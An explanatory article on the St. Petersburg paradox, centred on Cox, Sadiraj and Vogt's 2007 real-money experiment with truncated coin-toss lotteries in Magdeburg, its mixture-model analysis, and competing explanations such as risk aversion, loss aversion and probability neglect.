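# Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt's real-money experiment with truncated St. Petersburg lotteries

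## Why test the St. Petersburg paradox with a limited number of coin tosses?

The St. Petersburg paradox, a problem in the theory of choice under risk, concerns a coin-tossing game whose average payment is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play it. Mathematicians and economists have argued about the game since the eighteenth century, mostly without offering it to anyone for money. In February 2007, the economists James C. Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and Bodo Vogt ran an experiment at the University of Magdeburg with a version they could afford to pay out. They limited the game to between one and nine tosses and asked thirty people to stake their own money. They reported in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (2008) that the participants refused nearly half of the bets, although every bet cost less than it paid on average.

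### The original game

Nicholas Bernoulli, a mathematician from Basel, posed the problem in a letter of September 1713. His version used a die. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728, according to Neugebauer's historical survey (2010), *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. The name comes from the academy in St. Petersburg whose journal published an analysis by Nicholas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli in 1738.

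In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ dollars, so heads on the first toss pays 2 dollars, tails and then heads pays 4, two tails and then heads pays 8, and so on without limit.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payments, each multiplied by its probability. The first head falls on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value of the game is

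(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + (1/16 × 16) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The prize doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible toss adds one dollar to the game's expected value. Since the number of possible tosses has no limit, the expected value is infinite. Nearly all of it comes from runs of tails that a player will almost never see. The first ten tosses contribute 10 dollars, and the game goes past ten tosses only once in 1,024 plays on average.

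Expected value theory holds that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average payment. Someone who followed it would buy the game at any price, even if it took everything they owned, despite a 50% chance of getting back only 2 dollars. Cramer thought that no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats for a version whose prizes start at one ducat. If he was right, the theory overestimates what people would pay by an unlimited amount, because it predicts that they would accept any finite price.

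### Bernoulli's reply and the vocabulary of risk

Daniel Bernoulli kept the weighting by probability and changed the thing that gets the weights. In place of the amounts of money Bernoulli put their value to the person who receives them, which economists now describe with a utility function. Bernoulli chose the logarithm, on the argument that an extra ducat matters less the more ducats a person already has. Cox and Sadiraj (2008), in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small*, give the result for a player with no other wealth:

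(1/2) ln 2 + (1/4) ln 4 + (1/8) ln 8 + … = ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2 ln 2

The sum in brackets equals 2, which is also the average number of tosses in the game. Since 2 ln 2 equals ln 4, this player values the game the same as 4 dollars in hand. Bernoulli also took the player's existing wealth into account. He valued a game that starts at one ducat at two ducats for someone who owned nothing, about three for someone with 10 ducats, and about six for someone with 1,000.

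A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose a coin toss pays 16 euros on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value is 8 euros. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, so their certainty equivalent is 8 euros. A risk-averse person prefers a sure 8 euros to the toss, so theirs is lower. If utility is the square root of the amount, as Cramer had proposed, 16 euros have a utility of 4 and the toss has an expected utility of 2. Since 4 euros also have a utility of 2, the certainty equivalent is 4 euros. The square root and the logarithm are both concave, meaning that each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, and under expected utility theory this produces risk aversion.

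These terms work badly in the unlimited game because its expected value is infinite, so anyone who puts a finite value on it counts as risk averse. As Neugebauer points out, that includes a person who would pay 2^1000 dollars for one play, whom most observers would call reckless. If the expected value is finite, the terms can distinguish people who would pay less than that value from people who would pay more.

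### The objection that nobody could pay

A traditional rebuttal keeps expected value theory and objects to the game's premise. No host has unlimited money, so no host can credibly promise unlimited prizes, and a sensible player will value only the prizes the host could pay. *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, a later paper by Cox, Kroll and colleagues, attributes the point about credibility to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, writing in 1977. Neugebauer traces the argument from finite fortunes back to Buffon in 1777 and Poisson in 1837.

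Limiting the prizes has a surprisingly large effect on the game's expected value, which is infinite without a limit. Cox and colleagues suppose that the most a host can credibly pay is 2²⁵ dollars, or about 33.6 million. Prizes double up to that amount and then stop growing. Each of the first 24 tosses still adds one dollar to the expected value, for a total of 24 dollars. A run of 24 tails has probability 1/2²⁴ and now pays 2²⁵ dollars however long the run continues, which adds 2 dollars. The expected value is therefore 26 dollars, and doubling the amount the host can pay would raise it by one dollar.

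On this reckoning, expected value theory predicts that a person will decline to pay a large sum. Cramer made the equivalent calculation in 1728 for a different reason. He assumed that sums above 2²⁴ ducats would give no more pleasure than 2²⁴ ducats, and calculated an expected payment of 13 ducats in the game that starts at one ducat. A risk-neutral player facing a host with 2²⁴ ducats would therefore refuse to pay 20 ducats, although this refusal had looked like plain evidence against the theory.

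Joseph Bertrand objected to the rebuttal in 1889, suggesting that the host could pay in something more plentiful than coins, such as grains of sand. John Maynard Keynes doubted that a sane player would pay the expected value even to a host who could be trusted. Actual bids are a more serious difficulty. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, asked 220 people for the most they would pay for a game that starts at $1, and the median answer was $1.50. For a risk-neutral bidder, that answer makes sense only if the host can pay no more than $2, and few respondents can have believed that. But in an unlimited game the experimenter does not know how much each player thinks the host can pay, so a defender of expected value theory can always appeal to those beliefs to explain low bids.

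### A game that an experimenter can pay for

Cox and colleagues thought that neither the paradox nor its rebuttal addressed the empirical question of whether people follow expected value theory when prizes are bounded. With at most nine tosses, the largest prize is 2⁹, or 512 euros, which an experimenter can pay, so players have little reason to doubt the host. The expected value is also finite, so the experimenter can set a price slightly below it and see who buys, as anyone who follows expected value theory must.

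The limited game tests expected value theory directly, but it does not reproduce the gap between an infinite expected value and a bid of a few coins that made the original game famous. A person who refuses to pay €8.75 for a bet worth €9 on average is behaving cautiously, which is not paradoxical.

The mathematician Alexis Fontaine had already proposed limiting the game to 20 throws in the eighteenth century. A limited game also needs a rule for what happens if every toss comes up tails. It can pay the top prize anyway, as in the 26-dollar example, or pay nothing, as in the Magdeburg experiment.

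With three tosses, both rules give the player one dollar of expected value for each toss, or 3 dollars in total. They differ only when all three tosses are tails, which has a probability of 1/8. One rule pays nothing in that case, while the other pays the top prize of 8 dollars, which adds another dollar and makes the game worth 4. The difference is one dollar however many tosses are allowed, because the chance of N tails is 1/2ᴺ and the top prize is 2ᴺ dollars.

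| Maximum number of tosses (N) | Top prize | Expected value if N tails pay the top prize | Expected value if N tails pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 26 | 25 |

The choice of what to pay when every toss lands tails matters more for short games than for long ones. If the rule is to pay the top prize, a one-toss game always pays $2 and involves no gamble. If the rule is to pay nothing, the same game gives an even chance of $2 or zero, and the player loses the whole entry price with a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/512 in the nine-toss game. Because studies use different rules, their results for games with the same number of tosses are not always comparable. Hayden and Platt, for instance, let a run of tails earn one further doubling, so their three-toss game, which started at $1, had a top prize of $8 and an expected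 value of $2.50.

### The evidence before 2007

The paradox was old but rested on very little observation. Cox and Sadiraj describe its support as thought experiments and hypothetical choices. In the eighteenth century, Buffon hired a child to play the game 2,048 times and found an average payout of 4.9 ducats, but his experiment tested coins, not people's choices. A 1984 finance textbook reported that most students in one group would pay two or three dollars to play and that none would pay more than eight.

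The most careful of the early studies was Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave's *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (1989). They collected sealed bids in an imaginary auction, with no real money, from students and from professionals in fields such as statistics and economics. The participants bid on a game with prizes starting at 2 dollars, on two versions that added 5 or 10 dollars to every prize, and on one that doubled all the prizes. Both groups bid roughly in line with a rule of thumb proposed by the psychologist Michel Treisman, which values the game at the prize for the average number of tosses, which is two. In the basic game this gives 4 dollars, the same as Bernoulli's logarithm gives for a player with no other wealth, so bids on that game alone cannot separate the two explanations. When asked which versions they preferred, the novices kept to the rule of thumb, while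 a plurality of the experts seemed to follow some other strategy.

Hypothetical bids may be less misleading here than economists tend to fear. Hayden and Platt also had 20 people bid real money for the unlimited game, and their median bid of $1.75 did not differ significantly from the hypothetical $1.50. But 20 bidders are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and they too were bidding on a game that could produce prizes too large for anyone to pay.

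### From working paper to article, and the question of who was first

The Magdeburg experiment began as a supplement to a larger project. It first appeared in June 2007 in *Is There A Plausible Theory for Risky Decisions?*, a working paper that Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt wrote with Utteeyo Dasgupta. The paper is mainly about calibration, which means deriving what a theory must predict about large gambles if it is to explain why people refuse small ones. Its abstract mentions the truncated St. Petersburg bet in the last sentence, as additional evidence against risk neutrality. Cox and Sadiraj summarised the experiment again in their 2008 essay, next to a discussion of modified games that create the same paradox for newer theories of risk.

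After that, the two lines of work separated. On 27 February 2009, *Economics Bulletin* published the coin-tossing experiment as a separate short paper, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2009), *On the empirical relevance of st. petersburg lotteries*. All four authors continued the calibration argument in a revision that kept the original title but had a new subtitle, Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2012).

Cox and colleagues write in the short paper that many studies had tested expected value theory but, surprisingly, none with St. Petersburg lotteries. Given the hypothetical auction of 1989, this can be true only of experiments with real payments, and even among those it is unclear which came first. In his survey, Neugebauer, who was working independently on limited games, credits the Magdeburg group with the first experiments of this kind, in February 2007. But the survey also dates some of his own classroom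 auctions, in which students bid their own money for games with a maximum prize, to January and April 2007. A footnote mentions an earlier round in 2006, with 115 students and maximum prizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 euros in three of its four groups. Neugebauer left those data out of the main analysis because the median bids were below the smallest prize in the game.

A web questionnaire from the psychology department at Fullerton, *Instructions for St. Petersburg Gamble Decisions*, also offered choices between sure cash and games of two to ten tosses. The games paid nothing if no head appeared, and three participants drawn at random were to receive real prizes. The questionnaire is undated, so we can't tell from it which experiment came first. The Magdeburg experiment can safely be called one of the first to offer limited St. Petersburg games for real money, but on Neugebauer's own dates it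 was probably not the first.

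## How was the experiment run, and what did people choose?

Each of the thirty participants in Magdeburg received written instructions with two tables. One listed the prizes, up to 512 euros, and their probabilities. The other listed nine lotteries and their prices, with a blank column for "Yes" or "No". Bet N, the lottery with at most N tosses, had an expected value of N euros and cost 25 cents less than that.

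Participants staked their own money, but on one bet at most. After they had filled in the sheet, a ball drawn from a bingo cage determined which of the nine rows counted. If it was ball 6, anyone who had answered yes in row 6 paid €5.75 and played the six-toss game, while anyone who had answered no neither paid nor received anything. The experimenter thus got nine decisions from each person but had to play out at most one bet. The procedure also kept participants from counting on a win in one row to make up for a loss in another.

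The instructions, which Cox and colleagues reproduce in English, explain the four-toss game in full as an example but do not state the expected value of any bet. A participant who wanted to know it had to multiply each prize by its probability and add up the results. That is easy for anyone who notices that every product equals one euro, but Cox and colleagues mention no test of whether participants noticed this or understood the game in general.

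### The shortest and the longest bet

Bet 1 is a single coin toss that costs €0.75. Heads pays €2, a gain of €1.25, and tails pays nothing, a loss of €0.75. Each has probability 1/2, so the average gain is €0.25.

Bet 9 costs €8.75. Heads on the first toss pays 2 euros and leaves the player €6.75 down. A first head on the second toss pays 4 euros, and one on the third pays 8, which is still 75 cents less than the price. The player makes a profit only if the first three tosses are all tails and heads then comes up by the ninth. The probability of losing money is

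1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/512 = 449/512, or about 88%,

where the last term is the chance of nine tails in a row. In return, the player has a chance of 1 in 512 of winning the top prize and going home €503.25 richer.

The standard deviation measures how far the payments typically lie from their average. In bet 1 both possible payments, 0 and 2 euros, lie exactly 1 euro from the average of 1, so the standard deviation is 1 euro. For bet N, the average of the squared prizes is 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ, which equals 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2. Subtracting the square of the expected value gives the variance:

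variance of bet N = 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 − N²

The variance of the payments in bet 9 is 1,024 − 2 − 81 = 941, so their standard deviation is about 31 euros, compared with 1 euro in bet 1. The average gain is 25 cents in both bets.

### Acceptance fell from 87% to 17%

| Bet | Price (€) | Top prize (€) | Chance of losing money | Standard deviation (€) | People who accepted, of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
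| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 26 | 87% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4 | 25% | 1.4 | 26 | 87% |
| 3 | 2.75 | 8 | 63% | 2.2 | 24 | 80% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 16 | 56% | 3.7 | 19 | 63% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 32 | 78% | 6.1 | 16 | 53% |
| 6 | 5.75 | 64 | 77% | 9.5 | 13 | 43% |
| 7 | 6.75 | 128 | 76% | 14.3 | 8 | 27% |
| 8 | 7.75 | 256 | 75% | 21.1 | 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 8.75 | 512 | 88% | 30.7 | 5 | 17% |

A majority of participants accepted each of the first five bets, and a majority refused each of the last four. Participants refused 127 of the 270 offers (47%), and 26 of the 30 participants refused at least one.

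Four of the 30 people accepted all nine bets. Since 26 accepted bet 1, at most four refused every bet, so at least 22 accepted some bets and refused others. Many of them probably accepted the short games and stopped at some point, although Cox and colleagues report how many people accepted each bet, not each person's nine answers. At least one person did not follow that pattern, because five people accepted bet 9 and only four of them had accepted every earlier bet.

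### Allowing for mistakes

Strictly applied, expected value theory predicts no refusals, so the 26 people who refused at least one lottery contradicted it. But people misread tables and change their minds, so the theory could still be roughly right about someone who occasionally refused. Cox and colleagues therefore estimated how many participants were better described as refusers than as expected value maximisers who made mistakes.

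Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt used a mixture model, which treats the participants as a mix of types, each with its own pattern of choices and some rate of error. *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Harless and Camerer, 1994) introduced the method. It uses all the answers, while earlier tests had usually counted the ones that agreed with a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest.

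The Magdeburg model assumes two types of people. One type wants to accept all nine bets, as a risk-neutral person would. The other type, a share p of people, is so risk averse that it wants to refuse all nine. On each bet, a person of either type makes the opposite of the choice they want with probability e, the error rate.

Consider a hypothetical participant who sides with the majority on every bet, accepting bets 1 to 5 and refusing bets 6 to 9. If this person is an accepter, they have made five correct choices and four errors, which has a probability of (1 − e)⁵e⁴. If they are a refuser, they have made five errors and four correct choices, with a probability of e⁵(1 − e)⁴. Since nobody can observe the person's type, the model weights the two probabilities by the shares of the types:

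likelihood = (1 − p)(1 − e)⁵e⁴ + p e⁵(1 − e)⁴

Multiplying such likelihoods for all thirty participants gives the probability of the whole data set, and the estimates are the values of p and e that make this probability largest. Statisticians usually report its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is negative here and closer to zero when the model fits better.

Cox and colleagues fitted the model in three ways. They began with one error rate for all nine bets, then allowed different rates for short and long games, and finally left out the three cheapest bets.

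| Bets used | Error rate | Share of refusers | 90% interval | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.67 | −182 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.50 for bets 1 to 4, 0.14 for bets 5 to 9 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.91 | −164 |
| 4 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.87 | −103 |

All three intervals lie well above zero, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the data are significantly inconsistent with expected value theory. They describe the people who refused as not "risk neutral (or very slightly risk averse)". The words in parentheses are needed because a 25-cent discount is enough to persuade someone with a very mild dislike of risk to bet. The people who accepted may also include some who enjoy risk, since they too would buy every bet.

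Accounts of the experiment differ only in small details. Cox and Sadiraj give the share from the model with a single error rate as 0.49 instead of 0.48, with the same interval, probably because of rounding, since the interval's midpoint is 0.485. Cox and colleagues changed "bounded" games to "finite" ones in the abstract when they revised the working paper in January 2009, but the published article has "bounded".

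### Where the model fits badly

Neither type describes someone who accepts short games and refuses long ones. If each person accepts games up to some number of tosses and refuses longer ones, there are ten possible patterns, and the model includes only the two extremes. It treats the other eight as one of the two types plus errors, although at least 22 of the 30 participants accepted some games and refused others, and may have meant every choice.

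The classification of a hypothetical person who gave the majority answer in every game depends heavily on the assumed error rates. With one error rate for all games, the estimates imply a probability of about 73% that this person is an expected value maximiser who made four mistakes. With separate error rates for short and long games, they imply a probability of more than 99% that the same nine answers came from a refuser.

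The difference comes from the error rate of 0.50 for bets 1 to 4. At that rate, each type is equally likely to accept or refuse, so every choice on a short bet multiplies the likelihood of each type by 1/2. These choices therefore don't help distinguish accepters from refusers, and the estimated share of 0.77 depends entirely on bets 5 to 9. But people were not choosing at random on the short bets, because they accepted 95 of the 120 offers, or 79%, while an error rate of 0.50 implies about half. The high error rate is better read as a sign that the model is missing a type, because most people who went on to refuse the long games had wanted to play the short ones.

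The model with a single error rate has a similar defect, because it implies the same acceptance rate for every bet, about 51%, while the actual rates run from 87% to 17%. Its log-likelihood of −182 is barely better than the −187 from treating all 270 answers as fair coin tosses. A model with no types, which gives each bet its own acceptance rate, reaches about −145. It has nine parameters instead of two or three, but it is still clearly ahead after a common correction that subtracts one point for each parameter, at −154 against −184 for one error rate and −167 for two.

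The assumption of a constant error rate is also open to question. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared it with a model in which people judge the value of each option with random noise, and so err more often when two options are close in value. They used 80 people's answers to 100 choices between gambles, collected on two occasions. The constant rate generally fitted better, but the noise model fitted many individuals better, and Carbone and Hey thought it seriously misleading to look for one account of error that suits everybody.

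The noise model seems more natural for the Magdeburg refusers. A moderately risk-averse person may find bet 1 slightly worse than not playing and bet 9 much worse, and would then make more mistakes on the short bets. For expected value maximisers, however, the two accounts of error lead to the same prediction, because accepting is worth exactly 25 cents more than refusing on every bet. If the noise is equally strong throughout, their error rate should be the same for all nine bets. If long games are harder to evaluate, the noise may grow and acceptance may fall towards 50%, but it cannot fall below that if the noise is equally likely to favour either option.

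This allows a simpler test that does not depend on the two types. If all thirty people were expected value maximisers who made the right choice at least half the time, the probability that five or fewer would accept bet 9 would be less than 0.0002. Bet 9 is the most extreme of the nine results, but multiplying the probability by nine to allow for that still leaves it below 0.002. This is strong evidence, even with only thirty people, that they did not all follow expected value theory. The estimates of how many did not, which range from 48% to 77%, are much less reliable, and Cox and Sadiraj take the model too literally when they conclude that between 30% and 67% of the subjects are not risk neutral.

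### Limits of the design

A sample of thirty people is large enough to detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 87% to 17%, but too small to show exactly at which bet it happened. Sixteen people accepted bet 5, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 70% for its acceptance rate. In a second group of thirty, the majority could easily have started refusing one or two bets earlier or later. We also can't infer much from thirty people at one university about how common such refusals are in the general population.

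Each successive bet in the list of nine costs one euro more and adds one more prize, but is otherwise the same. Moving from bet 8 to bet 9, for instance, means paying one more euro for a 1 in 512 chance of 512 euros. Because the price, the top prize and the variance rise together, a person who starts refusing bets may be reacting to any of them. Someone who never spends more than 5 euros on a gamble would give the same answers as someone who dislikes variance or who ignores very small chances.

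The chance of losing money does not rise steadily. It drops slightly from 78% in bet 5 to 75% in bet 8, while acceptance falls from 53% to 20%. So a growing chance of loss cannot by itself explain the decline over those four bets, though the amount at stake was also growing.

The discount is 25 cents on every bet, which is a third of the price of bet 1 but only about 3% of the price of bet 9. An expected value maximiser would ignore the percentage, but anyone who judges bargains in proportion to the price would find the offers less and less attractive down the sheet, even without any dislike of risk. Discounts that grew with the price would have avoided this problem. All nine bets also appeared on one sheet from shortest to longest, which may encourage people to start with yes and look for a place to switch. Presenting the bets in random order would have shown whether it did.

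The incentives were also weak by the standard of the theory being tested. Only one of the nine rows counted, so each refusal cost a participant less than 3 cents in expected earnings, and refusing every bet cost 25 cents. Even if all thirty participants had accepted every bet, the experimenters would have expected to lose only €7.50. Someone who wanted to maximise expected value but found the arithmetic tedious therefore had little reason to finish it. This might explain a fair number of careless refusals, but carelessness should affect all rows about equally, since refusing costs the same in each.

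Finally, each bet was offered at only one price, so an answer shows whether a person would pay that price but not the most they would have paid. Someone willing to pay at most €8.70 for bet 9 and someone willing to pay at most €2 would both have answered no, although the first is almost risk neutral and the second is very cautious.

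## Does risk aversion explain the refusals?

Risk aversion fits the refusals well, but so do some other explanations. The expected profit stays at 25 cents while the spread of the payments grows about thirtyfold, so a risk-averse person would be taking more and more risk for the same expected profit.

The risk grows from bet 1 to bet 2 because bet 2 amounts to bet 1 plus a fair gamble for one euro, which a risk-averse person would rather do without. Bet 1 ends in a loss of €0.75 or a gain of €1.25. If the player then wins or loses €1 on another fair toss, the final result is a loss of €1.75 with probability 1/4, a gain of €0.25 with probability 1/2, or a gain of €2.25 with probability 1/4. Bet 2 has the same results and probabilities.

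Each later bet likewise amounts to the previous one plus a fair gamble, although the size of that gamble depends on the earlier result. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. Cox and colleagues state the result in their later paper for a version of the games with losses, and it also holds for the Magdeburg bets. Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse person who accepts one bet must therefore accept all the shorter ones, and will switch from yes to no at most once as the bets get longer.

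The bet at which a person switches from accepting to refusing depends on how risk averse they are, which the theory does not specify. Someone who subtracts 4 cents from the expected profit for each euro of standard deviation accepts bets 1 to 5 and refuses the rest, as the majority did. Someone who subtracts 10 cents accepts only bets 1 to 3. A suitable mix of such people can produce almost any steady decline in acceptance, so the good fit is weak evidence for risk aversion unless the rival explanations fit worse.

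Cox and colleagues do not test those rival explanations in their short paper. The tests below of loss aversion, probability neglect and the median rule are independent calculations from the prices, prizes and acceptance rates.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. In its simplest form, a person values each euro gained at 1 and each euro lost at some larger number, the loss weight, and accepts a bet if the average gain is at least the average loss multiplied by that weight. In every Magdeburg bet the average gain exceeds the average loss by 25 cents, so the largest weight at which a person still accepts is

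1 + 0.25 / average loss

In bet 5, which costs €4.75, the player loses €2.75 with probability 1/2, €0.75 with probability 1/4 and the whole price with probability 1/32. The average loss is 1.375 + 0.188 + 0.148 = €1.71, and a player would refuse the bet if they weighted losses more than about 1.15 times as heavily as gains.

| Bet | Average loss (€) | Largest loss weight at which a person accepts | Share who accepted |
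|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.67 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.57 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.15 | 53% |
| 6 | 2.40 | 1.10 | 43% |
| 7 | 3.12 | 1.08 | 27% |
| 8 | 3.84 | 1.07 | 20% |
| 9 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 17% |

A common choice for the loss weight is 2. The economist Colin Camerer used it in a 2005 calculation, described by Hayden and Platt, and found that a person would pay at most $17.55 for a St. Petersburg game with prizes of up to a billion dollars. But a person with this weight would refuse all nine Magdeburg bets, and the participants accepted 143 of the 270 offers.

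Letting the value of gains and losses grow less than proportionally to their size does not fix the problem with weighting losses twice as heavily as gains. In an example with square-root values, Cox and colleagues find that a person with this weighting still puts a negative value on every bet. With equal weights, the same person accepts only the first two.

Much smaller loss weights could account for the decline in acceptance. If people differ in their weights, the table implies that about half of the participants had a weight of no more than 1.15. That is much weaker loss aversion than economists usually assume.

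### Ignoring small probabilities

People who treat small probabilities as zero ignore the largest prizes, so they will find the long games overpriced even if they are not risk averse. Nicholas Bernoulli suggested in 1732 that people disregard probabilities below 1/32, and Neugebauer tested this idea by varying the top prize.

Neugebauer's game starts at 1 euro and pays the top prize if the run of tails reaches the limit. In his classroom auctions in Hannover, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and played for real. The median bid was €2.01 among 30 students when the top prize was 1,000 euros, and €2.00 among 47 students when it was 10,000. Another 22 students bid on a game with a top prize of 250 euros, and 28 bid on the unlimited game. The medians for these two groups were €1.50 and €1.85, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which median belongs to which group.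 None of the differences was statistically significant.

Neugebauer used shorter games to find where bids stop rising. Two student researchers asked 361 people in a Hannover university restaurant how much they would pay to play, and two of Neugebauer's colleagues ran real-money auctions with students in Granada.

| Top prize (€) | Hannover survey: people | Median offer (€) | Granada auctions: people | Median bid (€) |
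|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 16 | 50 | 2.00 | 40 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 51 | 3.00 | 44 | 1.58 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.00 | – | – |
| 64 | – | – | 59 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 85 | 3.00 | – | – |
| 128 | – | – | 28 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 (Hannover) or 1,024 (Granada) | 75 | 3.00 | 62 | 2.00 |

In both places people offered significantly more for a top prize of 32 euros than for one of 16, but raising the prize further made no significant difference. The survey answers were hypothetical and probably too high. The researchers then offered everyone the game for 5 euros, and only 19 of the 99 people who had said they would pay at least that much bought it.

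Neugebauer concludes that people ignore probabilities below 1/32. He calculates that his tests would very probably have detected a small further rise in bids, but he multiplies error rates from tests that share a sample, as if the tests were independent. Ignoring small probabilities also doesn't fully explain the low bids. When the top prize is €32, no prize has a probability below 1/32, so ignoring smaller probabilities would not reduce the game's value below its expected €3.50, yet all the median bids are lower than that. Neugebauer accepts that risk aversion or loss aversion probably plays a part too.

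Strong risk aversion can also produce flat bids. For a player with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and no other wealth, Neugebauer's game is worth €1.96 with a top prize of 32 euros and €2.00 with no limit. Logarithmic utility fits the bids less well below 32 euros. Raising the top prize from 16 to 32 euros should add only 4 cents to the bid, but the Granada median rose by 48 cents.

If people ignore prizes with a probability below the 1/32 cut-off, they should buy bets 1 to 5 in Magdeburg, which contain no such prizes and so keep their full expected values. They should start refusing at bet 6, where the 64-euro prize has a probability of 1/64. Without that prize, the bet is worth 5 euros but costs €5.75. Under the same cut-off, the later bets are also worth 5 euros and cost more. The majority did start refusing at bet 6. Because the cut-off comes from different people in other cities, this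 match is more impressive than a fit with a freely chosen degree of risk aversion.

The individual choices fit this cut-off less well. If everyone used it, acceptance would drop from nearly 100% at bet 5 to nearly zero at bet 6, but it only dropped from 16 people to 13. Different people may have different cut-offs, but that makes the explanation as flexible as risk aversion. A probability cut-off also cannot explain why four people refused bet 1, where both outcomes have a probability of 1/2.

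### Judging a game by its median

Hayden and Platt propose that people value a St. Petersburg game at its median payment instead of its mean. In their version, which starts at $1, half of plays pay $1 and the other half pay $2 or more. The median is by convention the midpoint between $1 and $2, or $1.50, which was also the median hypothetical bid.

A week in advance, the 20 people who bid real money received 5 or 10 dollars, so that the money would feel like their own. Each named a maximum price, and a random draw set the price. Anyone who had bid more than the drawn price paid it and played. The median bid was $1.75, slightly above the median payment but within the range from 1 to 2 dollars.

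Hayden and Platt also asked for hypothetical bids on games with a maximum of 3 to 15 tosses. The expected values ranged from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median payout was the same in every game, and the bids stayed at $1.50 or $2. When they multiplied all the prizes by a constant, the bids changed in proportion. When they offered 10, 100 or 1,000 repetitions, people bid more per game. The rule predicts this because the median of the average payout rises with the number of plays.

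Many respondents explained their bids, and Hayden and Platt count 41% of the comments as support for the median rule. But this count includes any remark about the chance of a particular outcome. Their example is a respondent who bid 8 dollars because that left a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even, which is not a judgement based on the median. They accept that other models may explain their data and do not claim that the rule applies to gambles in general.

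The median rule does not match the choices people made in Magdeburg. From bet 2 onwards, the median payment is 2 euros, because fewer than half of plays pay less than that and fewer than half pay more. Bet 1 pays 0 or 2 euros with equal probability, so its median, taken as the midpoint, is 1 euro. A person who follows the rule buys bet 1 for €0.75 and bet 2 for €1.75, but refuses bet 3 at €2.75. Yet 80% of participants accepted bet 3, and most also accepted bets 4 and 5. The difference in tasks may explain part of the mismatch, since people may think about the game differently when they have to name a price than when they see a price and answer yes or no.

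Counting correctly predicted choices gives a rough comparison of the explanations:

| Rule, if everyone followed it | Bets accepted | Choices predicted correctly, of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weight of 2 | None | 127 (47%) |
| Expected value | 1 to 9 | 143 (53%) |
| Median payment | 1 and 2 | 171 (63%) |
| Ignore probabilities below 1/32 | 1 to 5 | 199 (74%) |
| Loss weight of 1.12 | 1 to 5 | 199 (74%) |
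| Subtract 4 cents per euro of standard deviation | 1 to 5 | 199 (74%) |

No rule that assigns the same nine answers to everyone can predict more than 199 choices correctly. The last two rules reach that number because their parameters were picked to match the majority. The 1/32 cut-off also reaches it, though it was not picked that way. All three rules predict the same answers, so the Magdeburg data cannot distinguish between them.

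### The same games with losses and waiting times

Games in which players can only lose are a better way to separate the explanations. Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt described such games in a January 2009 working paper, with waiting time in place of money. Cox and colleagues published a fuller study in 2019 that also includes games with money losses.

The money experiment reversed the Magdeburg bets. Cox and colleagues offered 15 students N euros to play a game of at most N tosses, in which a first head on toss n cost them 2ⁿ euros. If no head appeared, they paid nothing. The students had received 10 euros two weeks earlier and had agreed in writing to cover any losses themselves. In the nine-toss game, a player had about a 7 in 8 chance of making a profit and a 1 in 512 chance of losing 503 euros.

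Refusals again rose with the number of tosses, from 40% for one toss to 47% for two and 67% for three, and kept rising in the longer games. Cox and colleagues argue that this rules out neglect of small probabilities. A person who ignored probabilities below 1/32 would expect to pay 5 euros in the nine-toss game and would receive 9 euros for playing it. Such a person should find longer games more attractive, but none of the 15 students showed that pattern.

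This is a good argument against the idea that people ignore small probabilities whatever is at stake. It is weaker against the idea that they ignore small chances of winning but not small chances of disaster. Neugebauer quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not a small chance of a great disaster. A student who ignores a 1 in 512 chance of winning 512 euros may well worry about an equal chance of having to pay that amount.

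Cox and colleagues argue against loss aversion on the grounds that a person who gives losses extra weight cannot want to play both a game and its mirror image, because every gain in one is a loss in the other. The first three bets were accepted by 87%, 87% and 80% of the Magdeburg participants, so if loss aversion explained their choices, at least as many should have refused the mirror images. Refusal rates were much lower than that for one and two tosses. For three tosses, two more refusals among the 15 students would have brought the rate up to the predicted minimum.

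The comparison has two weaknesses. Different people were offered the two sets of games, and the games are not exact mirror images, because the Magdeburg bets came with a 25-cent discount and the loss games did not. The paper's proof leaves out the discount. With the discount, a person can accept a Magdeburg bet that they would have refused at full price, so accepting it no longer implies refusing the mirror image.

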